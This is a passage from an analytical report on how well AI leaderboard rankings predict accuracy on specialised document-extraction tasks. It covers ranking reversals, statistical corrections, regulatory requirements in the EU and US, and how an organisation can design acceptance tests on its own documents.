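The ranking also depended on fine-tuning and prompts. When the researchers fine-tuned the eight models on the 200 notes, 7 of the 28 pairs changed order, more than between MMLU and the notes. Llama 3.1 8B rose from fifth to first. A second round of training, meant to reduce false extractions, raised the F1 of Qwen2.5 14B from 0.73 to 0.86 but lowered that of Gemma 2 9B from 0.60 to 0.02. Three separate attempts to write prompts for Qwen2.5 7B gave F1 scores from 0.53 to 0.66, a range about five times the gap between third and sixth place among the ten models.

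Even the best system, Qwen2.5 14B after both rounds of training, missed about a fifth of the marked items. The scoring was also lenient. An item counted as correct if it was at least 80% similar to the answer, using a measure that compares the shorter text with the best-matching part of the longer one. Under this rule, "Stage II" matches "Stage III" perfectly, although they are different diagnoses. Requiring exact values, as an auditor would, might change the ranking again.

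### Questions about drug labels

Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) built *FDARxBench* with staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who read drug labels when they assess applications for generic drugs. The benchmark, from March 2026, has 17,223 questions about 700 labels. It tests reasoning over a document rather than extraction, but it resembles regulated extraction because the reader is a regulator and the answer has to come from the text.

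Language models wrote the questions, and three FDA reviewers rated a sample of 50 for relevance. The hardest type, called multi-hop, requires facts from two sections of a label. One question, for example, requires comparing the peak blood level after a 10 mg dose with the strength of the solution on sale. The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Given the whole label, the models answered 26% to 47% of these questions correctly. That rose to between 65% and 82% when the researchers supplied only the relevant passages, so much of the difficulty is in finding them.

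Xiong and colleagues then correlated the multi-hop scores with the same models' scores on four established benchmarks. The intervals in the table are approximations based on the sample size.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Pearson's r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt | Scientific reasoning | 0.21 | −0.49 to 0.74 |
| HLE | Difficult academic questions | 0.12 | −0.55 to 0.70 |
| GDPval-AA | Practical work tasks | −0.02 | −0.64 to 0.62 |
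| MedQA | Medical exam questions | −0.41 | −0.83 to 0.30 |

To find such an interval, one first converts r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with standard error 1/√(n − 3).

For MedQA, z is −0.436 and the standard error is 1/√7, or 0.378. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives −1.176 and 0.305, and converting back gives −0.83 and 0.30.

Xiong and colleagues warn that the sample is small but still call the MedQA result "particularly telling". They suggest that MedQA tests memorised medical knowledge, whereas their questions test inference from a text. They may be right, but the interval includes zero, so the result from ten models doesn't establish that better exam scores go with worse reading of labels. The result is evidence against a strong positive relation, though this conclusion also needs some caution because comparing four benchmarks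 makes an extreme value in one of them more likely by chance.

Grading errors probably weakened all four correlations, because random errors pull a correlation towards zero. A language model graded the answers, and it agreed with the human consensus on 11 of the 15 multi-hop answers checked.

Rankings also varied within the benchmark, where 11 of the 45 pairs of models changed order between single-section and multi-hop questions about the same labels. GPT-4o mini ranked third on multi-hop questions and eighth on single-section ones.

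Some questions had no answer in the label, and the correct response was to say so. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, had the best overall score on this task despite having the worst multi-hop score. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 23% of the unanswerable questions, while no other model exceeded 4%, but it also refused the fewest answerable questions. Extraction systems make the same trade-off when a field may need to be left blank, and a general accuracy score doesn't show whether a model is more likely to fill in a missing value or omit one that is present.

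### Public and hidden scores in one competition

A ranking can change even when the task stays the same. In a 2025 competition, 149 teams built AI agents for industrial maintenance. The agents had to plan a series of steps, use software tools and act on the results. The teams saw their scores on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on hidden ones. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) lists the match between public and hidden ranks among the competition's weaknesses.

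In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) report a Spearman's ρ of 0.69 between the public and hidden rankings of 20 teams in the planning track. In the execution track, ρ was −0.13 across 13 teams, with a 95% interval from −0.64 to 0.45. They treat the execution result as only suggestive, which is sensible because, with 13 teams, it is compatible with a moderate positive correlation.

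The planning result is more informative. Hidden scores were 11.3 points lower than public scores on average, so the claim about score levels failed, but the teams' ranking partly held. Ties in the public scores explain part of the disagreement between the two rankings. The 20 teams had only eight different public scores, so at least 16 pairs of teams were tied.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites a comparison across different tasks by Bandel and colleagues, who found rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between six agent benchmarks. If the scores are roughly jointly normal, those correlations correspond to reversal rates of about 39% and 17%, respectively. MMLU's 18% reversal rate on the dental notes is at the favourable end of that range.

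### Ranking systems by predictive validity

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues argue that leaderboards should report predictive validity, which they define as the correlation between a system's rank on the test and its rank on data outside the test. They propose three ways to measure it:

- Hold back a random part of the benchmark and check whether the ranking on the rest predicts the ranking on that part.
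- Hold back a whole category, for example by ranking agents on chillers and testing them on hydraulic pumps.
- Alter the wording, equipment names or dates in each task, or add irrelevant details.

The second check is the most useful one for a buyer of extraction software to copy. The buyer could rank systems on one document type and see whether the ranking stays the same on another.

A correlation describes a whole set of systems, so it can't rank them individually. For that they propose a score for each system c:

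PV(c) = α · mean score − β · rank variation − γ · score spread,

where rank variation is the standard deviation of the system's rank across the three checks, and score spread is the interquartile range of its scores on individual tasks. They haven't set the weights α, β and γ. One odd feature is that a system whose rank improves on unusual inputs loses as many points as one whose rank falls by the same amount.

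Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues have not yet run the experiment, but they say in advance what would refute their position. For it to stand, all of these must hold:

1. The rank correlation between the test and outside data is below 0.85 on at least two of the three checks.
2. In at least 10% of the random splits, a system from the top three falls out of the top five.
3. Systems with higher mean scores also vary more outside the test, with a correlation above 0.2.
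4. The top ten by the new score and the top ten by mean score have a Jaccard overlap below 0.85. This is the number of systems in both lists divided by the number in either.

Stating these conditions before collecting data is good practice, but some of them are easy to meet. The fourth condition holds even if the two top tens differ by only one system, since the overlap is then 9/11, or 0.82. Noise alone could produce the result the first condition requires, because two small tests of the same ability often correlate below 0.85.

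The argument also relies on a misreading of the rebuilt ImageNet test. The paper cites the test as a classic case of model rankings changing under a modest shift, but Recht and colleagues found that accuracy fell while the rankings hardly changed.

### Differences between subject areas

Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) report in *CoEval* that model rankings change considerably from one subject to another. CoEval is their software for ranking models without human labels, in which language models write the questions, answer them and grade one another's answers. Apartsin and Aperstein used it to compare six models on clinical reasoning, legal analysis, mathematics and explaining code, with 25 questions in each area. Kendall's τ between the rankings in two areas averaged 0.19 over the six pairs of areas, so on average about 40% of the pairs of models changed order from one area to another.

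| Area | Order of the six models, best first | Pairs reversed from the overall order |
|---|---|---|
| All areas | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo | – |
| Legal | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 |
| Clinical | GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2 of 15 |
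| Code | GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemini Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 of 15 |
| Mathematics | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B | 6 of 15 |

The authors conclude that a general leaderboard misleads most practitioners, because the overall winner is best in only one of four areas. But a buyer who uses a leaderboard compares the overall ranking with the ranking in a single area, rather than comparing areas with each other, and the table gives a milder result for that comparison. Across the four areas, 13 of 60 model pairs (22%) changed order, and the overall winner never fell below third place. These figures somewhat overstate how well the overall ranking predicts the area rankings, because each area supplies a quarter of the overall questions.

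The 0.19 itself is also open to doubt. Apartsin and Aperstein are promoting a tool meant to replace general leaderboards, so they benefit from finding that rankings differ. No human experts ranked the models in these four areas. Twenty-five questions is also a small sample, and when they resampled the questions, the top-ranked model on code stayed first only 60% of the time.

The software's best method ranked 13 models close to their true order on science questions with known answers (Spearman's ρ = 0.95). On summaries, its panel of judges correlated at only 0.23 with a standard automatic score.

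A general benchmark can contain differences of this kind without its average showing them. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called HARMONY of how evenly a model performs across the parts of a benchmark. They first sort the questions into k groups, putting questions together if the model gives similar probabilities to the possible answers. If group i contains a share wᵢ of the questions and the model's accuracy on it is aᵢ, the average accuracy is μ = Σwᵢaᵢ. Each group then gets a weight

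pᵢ ∝ wᵢ · exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²),

scaled so that the weights add up to 1. The constant b depends on how much the group accuracies typically differ. HARMONY is the entropy of these weights divided by its maximum:

H = −(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln k.

HARMONY is close to 1 when the groups are similar in size and a system's scores on them are all near its average. Suppose a benchmark has four groups of documents of equal size. A system that scores 92%, 91%, 90% and 89% on them has a HARMONY of 0.98. One that scores 94%, 92%, 90% and 60% has a HARMONY of 0.12, because only the 90% score is close to its average of 84%.

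Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured evenness for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 open models, and found large differences between benchmarks. They then removed questions that closely resembled others, cutting more from the less even benchmarks. Scores stayed about the same on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but shifted considerably on PubMedQA, which asks about medical research. PubMedQA's original average had therefore partly reflected which kinds of questions were most numerous.

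HARMONY measures how uneven performance is within a benchmark, not robustness to inputs from outside it. It also doesn't identify which group is weak, so scores for each document type are more informative to a buyer who can see them. HARMONY is most useful as a warning when a leaderboard publishes only an average.

### Luck at the top of a leaderboard

Luck helps decide which system leads a leaderboard, so the leader's score is probably a little too high, a bias called the winner's curse. Suppose five systems each have a true accuracy of 90% and are tested on 200 documents. Each score then has a standard error of 2.1 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the five scores will average about 92.5%, which is 2.5 points above the systems' true accuracy.

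Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured its size on 14 public benchmarks. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks with 173 entries, most of which combine a model with agent software. They estimated the inflation as follows:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank all the entries on that draw.
2. Record how far the winner's score on the draw exceeds its score on all 500 tasks.
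3. Repeat this 5,000 times and take the average.
4. Multiply by √(268/500), or about 0.73, because the full set is larger and so less noisy than a draw.

They use draws smaller than the full set because the ordinary method, which draws all 500, can fail when several entries are nearly tied.

Two entries shared first place with 79.2%. The 0.9-point correction lowers both to 78.3%. That is more than 7 of the 13 increases in this benchmark's record during 2025.

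The order is uncertain. In the same draws, the top two entries came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-placed entry 26.4%. Xu and colleagues gave each entry a range of ranks covering at least 80% of the draws, and grouped neighbouring entries whose ranges shared a rank. The leading group contained 13 of the 173 entries, but would contain 24 with 95% ranges.

On 12 of the 14 benchmarks, two or more models shared the lead. The largest correction was 3.9 points, on an instruction-following test with only 50 tasks, where 19 of 81 models shared the lead. Halving the inflation takes roughly four times as many tasks.

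The correction was tested by ranking models on half the tasks of each benchmark and rescoring them on the other half. The top-ranked model's score was off by an average of 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 points after it.

This method accounts only for chance in the choice of tasks. Contamination could inflate a score further, and a model that clearly leads on programming may still be a poor choice for reading loan files. But a buyer can reasonably treat the 13 entries as tied on this benchmark and choose among them on other grounds.

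### Why agreement is weaker among the leaders

Even if chance had no effect on scores, general scores would predict specialised scores less well among the top models than among all models, an effect called range restriction. Suppose a model's specialised score is a linear function of its general score, plus scatter from everything the general test doesn't measure. The top models differ less in general score, but the scatter is just as large among them, so it accounts for more of the variation in their specialised scores.

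If r is the correlation across all models, r² is the share of the variance in specialised scores that the line explains, and 1 − r² is the share due to scatter. Let u be the leaders' spread in general score (its standard deviation) divided by the spread among all models. The explained part shrinks from r² to r²u², so the correlation among the leaders is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

When the spread of scores shrinks to a quarter, a correlation of r = 0.9 falls to r′ = 0.225/√(0.19 + 0.0506) ≈ 0.46. If the scores are roughly normal, the reversal rate rises from 14% to 35%. The table gives other cases.

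| Correlation across all models | Half the spread | A quarter | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The top row corresponds to the tightest fits supporting accuracy on the line, with an R² of 0.996. Agreement that close persists even among models with a tenth of the spread in scores. A correlation of 0.9 looks nearly as strong in a chart, but it helps little in choosing among models with similar scores.

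Range restriction can explain several seemingly conflicting findings. Lunardi and colleagues found that rewording questions hardly changed the order of 34 models whose accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, while Jo and Wilson found reversals among seven small models. In the ecology tests, Spearman's ρ fell from 0.55 for all models to 0.42 for those above 75% on ImageNet. The range-restriction formula predicts roughly that fall if the spread among the better models is about 70% of the spread among all models.

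MMLU's 18% reversal rate on the dental notes also calls for caution, because it comes from eight models whose F1 scores range from 0.33 to 0.78. For a buyer choosing among models whose MMLU scores are half as spread out as those of the eight, the formula implies a reversal rate of about 29%. However, the researchers had already picked their candidates partly by MMLU, so the MMLU and F1 rankings might agree more across all open models than they did in this study.

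The drug-label results are harder to explain by a narrow spread of scores among the models tested. If the true correlation with MedQA were 0.9 across all models and the ten tested had a quarter of the full spread, the expected correlation among those ten would be 0.46, which is outside the interval of −0.83 to 0.30. For this explanation to hold, the ten models' scores would have to be even closer together, or the true correlation would have to be weaker than 0.9.

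This explanation can't account for some results at all. The formula never changes the sign of a correlation, so it can't explain the results on chest X-rays and online comments, where better models did worse. Nor can it explain differences between tests of the same systems, such as the document parsers that Cui and colleagues and Afolabi and Lee compared. The kind of input accounted for the difference in Cui and colleagues' test, where the ranking on scans agreed much more closely with the ranking in uneven light than with the ranking on skewed photographs.

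A correlation alone also doesn't show how much lower the wrong model would score. Suppose specialised scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across all models. If r is 0.998, two models with the same general score differ by about 0.7 points on average on the specialised task, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. If r is 0.9, they differ by about 5 points. Both figures assume that the scatter is the same at every level of the general score, but on the tissue slides from a new hospital, the scatter was far larger among the models with the best standard scores.

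## What regulators and public buyers ask of evidence about accuracy

A company or public body that buys an extraction system may later have to show a supervisor or auditor why it trusted the output. Much of the current law and guidance ties that evidence to what US drug regulators call the context of use, meaning the particular job a model does in answering a particular question. Copying incomes from pay slips into a mortgage register and copying blood test results from hospital records into a drug trial's data are different contexts of use, even if the same software does both. A leaderboard score has no context of use, so its value as evidence depends on how strictly each text requires one and whether the text is law or only advice.

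### When the EU treats extraction as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets accuracy requirements only for high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, access to public benefits and assessing people's creditworthiness. Software that reads suppliers' invoices for an accounts department is not high-risk, because that use isn't listed.

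Software that reads loan applications is a closer case. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, and a system qualifies if it does any one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects departures from earlier decisions, without replacing human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

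Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. That is almost exactly what structured extraction does. A recital helps courts interpret the law but isn't a rule, so a vendor still has to satisfy the article.

The exemption does not apply to listed systems that profile people, which are always high-risk, however narrow their task. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, health or reliability. The table applies these rules to software that a lender uses when deciding on loans. Its classifications are an interpretation of the Act, not official rulings.

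| What the software does with a loan file | Probable class |
|---|---|
| Copies the stated income and loan amount into a form | Not high-risk |
| Sorts pages into pay slips, bank statements and letters | Not high-risk |
| Decides which deposits are regular income and returns a monthly figure | Unclear |
| Rates the applicant's reliability from spending on the bank statements | High-risk |

In the third row, the software assesses the applicant's economic situation, which comes close to the definition of profiling, although a vendor could call it extraction because the output is one more field in the schema. Adding a field called "stable monthly income" could therefore move a product into the high-risk class without any change to the model. A vendor that relies on the exemption has to document its reasoning before selling the system.

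None of this depends on the software's accuracy. The recital treats such tasks as posing only limited risks, which is doubtful when nobody checks the output. If software misreads an income of $62,000 as $26,000, the applicant may lose the loan, just as if a scoring model had made the mistake. But EU data protection law separately requires personal data to be accurate, whichever class the software is in.

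### Accuracy under Article 15

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. In the instructions for use, the vendor must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured. Article 15 sets no minimum figure, but Article 9 requires the vendor to test against measures and thresholds that it set in advance and that suit the system's intended purpose. Article 10 requires the test data to take account of the setting in which customers will use the system. For credit assessment, the vendor checks its own compliance, and no outside body has to repeat the tests.

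A vendor could mention a leaderboard score in its instructions, but a rank can't serve as a threshold, and the test data would have to resemble the customer's documents. Public benchmarks could become more important later, because Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. If an official EU standard adopted one, a vendor that met the standard could presume it complied with the requirements the standard covers.

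These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July. The trade body Leaseurope (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the amendment as mainly a change of deadlines that keeps the Act's risk-based approach. A lender that signs a three-year contract now for a high-risk system would still be using it when the requirements take effect.

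### Seven steps for a drug company

The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) gives the most explicit method for judging a model in its context of use. It covers models whose output supports regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, as the trade publication Citeline's *Artificial Intelligence* explains. It does not cover a model that only helps a company's staff search old correspondence.

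The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) summarises the method as a seven-step process for establishing whether a model's output is credible for a specific context of use. Suppose a company wants a language model to copy liver test results from scanned hospital records into the safety data for a new drug. The steps would go roughly as follows:

1. Define the question of interest. Here it is whether the drug damages the liver.
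2. Define the context of use. The model reads lab reports from the trial's hospitals and returns each test's name, value, unit and date for the safety analysis.
3. Assess the model risk, which combines model influence and decision consequence.
4. Plan how to establish that the output is credible, including the test data and the measures of performance.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
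7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this context of use.

Model influence is how much the model's output counts compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the harm would be if the decision were wrong. In the liver example, the consequence is serious whatever the company does, because missing the damage could injure patients. Influence is high if the model's values go straight into the analysis, but low if a clerk also types in every value from the original and the company resolves each difference.

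The same model, with the same error rate, can therefore need much stronger evidence in one arrangement than in the other. The FDA's example is software that checks how full drug vials are. A wrong dose could do serious harm, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials before releasing a batch, so less depends on the software.

The test data in step 4 should be independent of the data used to develop the model and relevant to the context of use. If a company finds its model inadequate in step 7, it can give the model up, add other evidence so that less depends on it, test more rigorously, put controls around it or change how it works. A leaderboard score might help the company explain in step 4 why it picked this model over another, but would hardly help in step 7, because no public benchmark contains the lab reports of the hospitals in the trial.

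FDA guidance of this kind is a recommendation, and companies may propose other methods. The FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still gives the January 2025 version of the guidance and also lists good-practice principles from January 2026.

Annex 22, a set of draft rules for medicines manufacturing that the European Commission put out for comment in July 2025, goes further. It would have manufacturers set acceptance criteria before testing, at a level no lower than the performance of the process the model replaces. It would also exclude generative models from critical manufacturing work, regardless of their leaderboard rank.

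### Banks and purchased models

US bank supervisors' main guidance on models was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7 until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Under the new guidance, a bank that buys a model should still have it validated, by its own staff or by outsiders. Sound practice includes understanding the model's design, development data and performance, even though the vendor may keep its code and data secret. The bank should then keep comparing the model's output with real outcomes to check that it remains accurate and fit for purpose. Where a model's theory is hard to evaluate, the bank may instead compare the model with others, which is close to what a leaderboard does. But that comparison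 is only one part of validation, and the check against real outcomes has to relate to the bank's own business use.

Most extraction software now on sale falls outside this guidance, which defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The guidance excludes software with fixed rules, such as a template that always reads the box in the top right corner. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, including products built on large language models, because the agencies consider the technology too new and fast-changing. An older machine-learning reader might be covered, if copying a borrower's name counts as a quantitative estimate. For anything excluded, the agencies let banks choose suitable controls through their own risk management.

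The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled this gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for what it used to call AI, so the framework covers a program that reads pay slips.

The OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by what could happen if it fails, how much it is allowed to do on its own and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. By the same reasoning, a bank might need stronger controls on a basic extractor that files records unchecked than on the top-ranked model if a clerk confirms every value that model extracts.

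According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), monitoring under the framework may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. For an extraction system, such an event might involve an atypical input, such as a faxed amendment that changes the size of a loan. The framework also lets a bank adapt its checks to how often a model changes, which is useful when a vendor updates the model behind a product several times a year.

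State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the agencies' umbrella group had published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use.

The most concrete accuracy test for a US mortgage lender is older than any of this. Examiners check the HMDA register against the loan files the same way whether a clerk, a template or a language model filled it in. A lender must therefore produce accurate records even though the model guidance leaves out generative AI.

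### US federal purchasing

Federal agencies have the most specific instructions about test data, in memorandum M-25-22, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. The memorandum, reproduced in AGORA's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), applies to contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025, except those for national security systems. It also exempts common commercial products in which AI is a minor part, such as a word processor that corrects spelling, but it would probably cover a product bought mainly for its AI extraction.

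The memo calls for testing at three stages. During market research, agencies should seek demonstrations and tests in conditions close to real use, where practicable. When they evaluate proposals, they must test the offered systems "to the greatest extent practicable", which gives agencies some leeway when time is short. After the award, the contract must let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter.

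The memo sets conditions on data in its terms for this later monitoring. For any independent evaluation, an agency must use test data that it has defined itself. The vendor should not have access to the test data, which should be as similar as possible to the data the system will process in use. The memo doesn't repeat these conditions for tests before the award, but the reasons for them apply equally there. An agency may let the vendor do the testing if the agency watches closely and gets results detailed enough to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

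A public benchmark can't meet these conditions if its questions and answers are online, because any vendor can read them. A benchmark with hidden answers could prevent that, but the agency would still need to show that the benchmark's documents resemble its own.

Other federal texts add to this:

- A companion memo, M-25-21, requires testing before deployment for what it calls high-impact AI, along with an impact assessment and ongoing monitoring, as the law-firm note *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* explains.
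- OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to put requirements about unbiased output into their purchasing rules for large language models. Users must also have a way to report violations. The memo lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.
- The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, set AI-specific purchasing rules that took effect on 19 October 2026. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reported that they include some changes that industry groups had asked for.

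The AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023 and any buyer can use, recommends demonstrating a system's performance under conditions similar to those in which it will run, and documenting how far the results apply beyond them. In AI 800-2, NIST's January 2026 draft on automated benchmark evaluations, the evaluator decides what to measure before selecting a benchmark. A buyer who chooses a product from a leaderboard reverses that order and relies on someone else's decision about what to measure.

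### Law, instructions and advice

The texts differ more in force than in what they ask for. The table gives their position in early December 2026.

| Text | Force | Who shows accuracy, and on what |
|---|---|---|
| HMDA reporting rules | Law, applies now | Examiners compare register entries with the lender's files |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Law, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | The vendor, on data suited to the intended purpose |
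| M-25-22 | Binding on federal agencies, and on vendors through their contracts | The agency, on its own data, kept from the vendor |
| FDA guidance on AI | Advice, January 2025 draft | The drug company, on data relevant to the context of use |
| SR 26-2 | Advice, excludes generative AI | The bank or an outside validator, on real outcomes |
| OCC framework | A guide for examiners, with no new requirements for banks | Depends on the use and its consequences |
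| NIST framework | Voluntary | The organisation, in conditions similar to use |

Failing to follow the advice in SR 26-2 won't in itself bring supervisory criticism, but the agencies can act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. A bank with no evidence that its purchased software works on its own documents would then be in a weak position. A private lender has no duty to follow M-25-22, but the memo's conditions on data are short enough to copy into a private contract.

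### The case for and against leaderboards as evidence

None of these texts forbids buyers to consult a leaderboard, and there are good reasons to do so. A county office that wants to digitise its property records may have no one who can test a dozen systems, but it can consult a leaderboard for free. Every product on the leaderboard has taken the same test, which isn't true of the accuracy figures in vendors' brochures. Because the test is public, a losing bidder or an auditor can check the result, and anyone can find mistakes in the answer key. M-25-22 calls for thorough market research, and a leaderboard is a reasonable place to start. Buyers can use it to rule out products that score far below the leaders, since large gaps in general scores are more likely than small ones to persist on specialised tasks.

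Cutting a list of twelve products to four saves a buyer eight rounds of installation, security review and price negotiation. But most of the work in a private test is labelling documents with the correct answers, which the buyer must do once however many products it tests.

One argument against relying on leaderboards is that they may rank a model, while the buyer receives a product whose software, settings and update schedule can each affect how well the model performs. A rank also does not show whether the top model is accurate enough on the buyer's own documents.

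Official use could make the scores weaker evidence. If agencies awarded points for a high rank, vendors would have more to gain from the benchmark-specific training that Gordienko and colleagues analysed, and a contract worth millions would cover much of its cost.

Several agencies or lenders with similar forms could instead build a shared test, keep the documents hidden from vendors and publish the scores for each form. This would keep much of the low cost and comparability of a leaderboard while coming closer to the conditions in M-25-22. The memo already provides for a shared repository for agencies to exchange tools and knowledge about buying AI. Privacy would be the main obstacle, because real loan files and medical records contain personal data, and invented replacements may lack the crooked scans and handwritten corrections that the test should include. Each agency or lender would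 still have to check the system on its own documents, since a system that reads one county's property records well may misread another's.

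## Acceptance tests on an organisation's own documents

An acceptance test runs a system on an organisation's own documents and compares the result with a pass mark set beforehand. Suppose a lender wants software to copy 40 fields from each loan file into its mortgage register. The lender can take a sample of past files, have people write down the correct values and count the software's errors. This directly tests whether the software is accurate enough for the lender's files, which a leaderboard can't do. But an affordable sample leaves a lot of doubt about rare errors and rare documents.

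### Choosing which systems to test

The lender will probably want to test three or four products rather than twelve. A leaderboard can help the lender drop the weakest ones, especially if it includes separate scores for documents like the lender's own.

Cutting the list too short risks dropping the best system. Suppose leaderboard scores predict accuracy on the lender's files with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 4 points. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of 4√2, or 5.7 points. A rival predicted to be 5 points worse than the leader will then be better 19% of the time. If there are five such rivals, a lender that tests only the leader will drop the best system about 47% of the time. If the five rivals are predicted to be 10 points worse, the figure is 13%. The lender should therefore cut the list where there is a large gap in scores, rather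 than keep a fixed number of products.

In two published tests, a shortlist of the top five parsers on clean pages would have left out the parser that did best on real captures. The best parser on Du and colleagues' photographs of document pages had ranked sixth on the digital originals. The best parser on PureDocBench's real captures had also ranked sixth on clean pages.

*Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) compares five models on four sets of texts by counting the documents with every field right. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average scores across three of the sets. On the fourth, insurance claims, both got 30% of documents right, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 40%. The published percentages are consistent with a set of only 30 claims, so the difference may be three documents.

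The lender can run every candidate on about 20 files before labelling anything. This is enough to find products that crash, take hours or return incomplete lists. In the dental-notes study, two of the 12 models chosen from leaderboards never finished writing their prompts.

### Fields and the cost of each error

The lender next has to write down what counts as correct for each field, including when it should be blank, and what each kind of error costs. For example, a wrong loan amount might cost $100 to correct and a missing phone number $1. On 1,000 files, system A gets 5 amounts wrong and misses 10 phone numbers, costing $510. System B gets 1 amount wrong and misses 200 phone numbers, costing $300. System B is cheaper even though it makes 201 errors and system A makes 15.

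Writing these rules usually takes more than one attempt. Chuang and colleagues had four dentists label the 200 development notes in four rounds, and the group revised the definitions after each round.

### Drawing the sample

The lender should draw files at random from everything it received over a recent period, including files that its clerks found hard to read. It shouldn't let a vendor choose them.

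Suppose a system makes no errors in n independent documents. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If a system makes no errors on 300 documents, the upper bound on its error rate is about 1%. Showing that it gets 99.9% of documents right would take about 3,000 documents without an error.

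The bound is much weaker for atypical documents. If 2% of the files are faxes, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 20. Even if the system reads all 20 correctly, its error rate on faxes could be as high as 14%. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 faxes read without an error, which would require a random sample of about 3,000 files.

It is cheaper to pick out extra faxes deliberately. Suppose the lender tests 300 ordinary files and 60 faxes, and finds errors in 3 of the ordinary files (1%) and 12 of the faxes (20%). To estimate the overall rate, it has to weight each group by its real share:

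0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20% = 1.4%.

Dividing the 15 errors by the 360 documents gives 4.2%, which is too high because the sample has a far higher share of faxes than the lender's normal mix.

Oversampling only works for kinds of document that the lender can recognise. The lender can search by sender, file type or scan quality, or look at files that clerks have corrected. Only a random sample can turn up a kind that nobody thought of, and it may still miss rare ones. A kind that makes up one file in a thousand has only a 63% chance of appearing in a random sample of 1,000.

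Some values are rare even in ordinary documents. The 1,000 test notes that Chuang and colleagues used contained 1,122 mentions of a general medical condition but only 9 of the patient's race. If a system got all 9 right, its true error rate on that field could still be 28%.

### Why fields don't count as separate tests

With 40 fields in each of 300 files, the lender has 12,000 values to check, which sounds like a very large test. But one bad scan can spoil many fields at once. If ρ is the correlation between errors in the same document and m is the number of fields per document, the sample is worth

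(number of fields) / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

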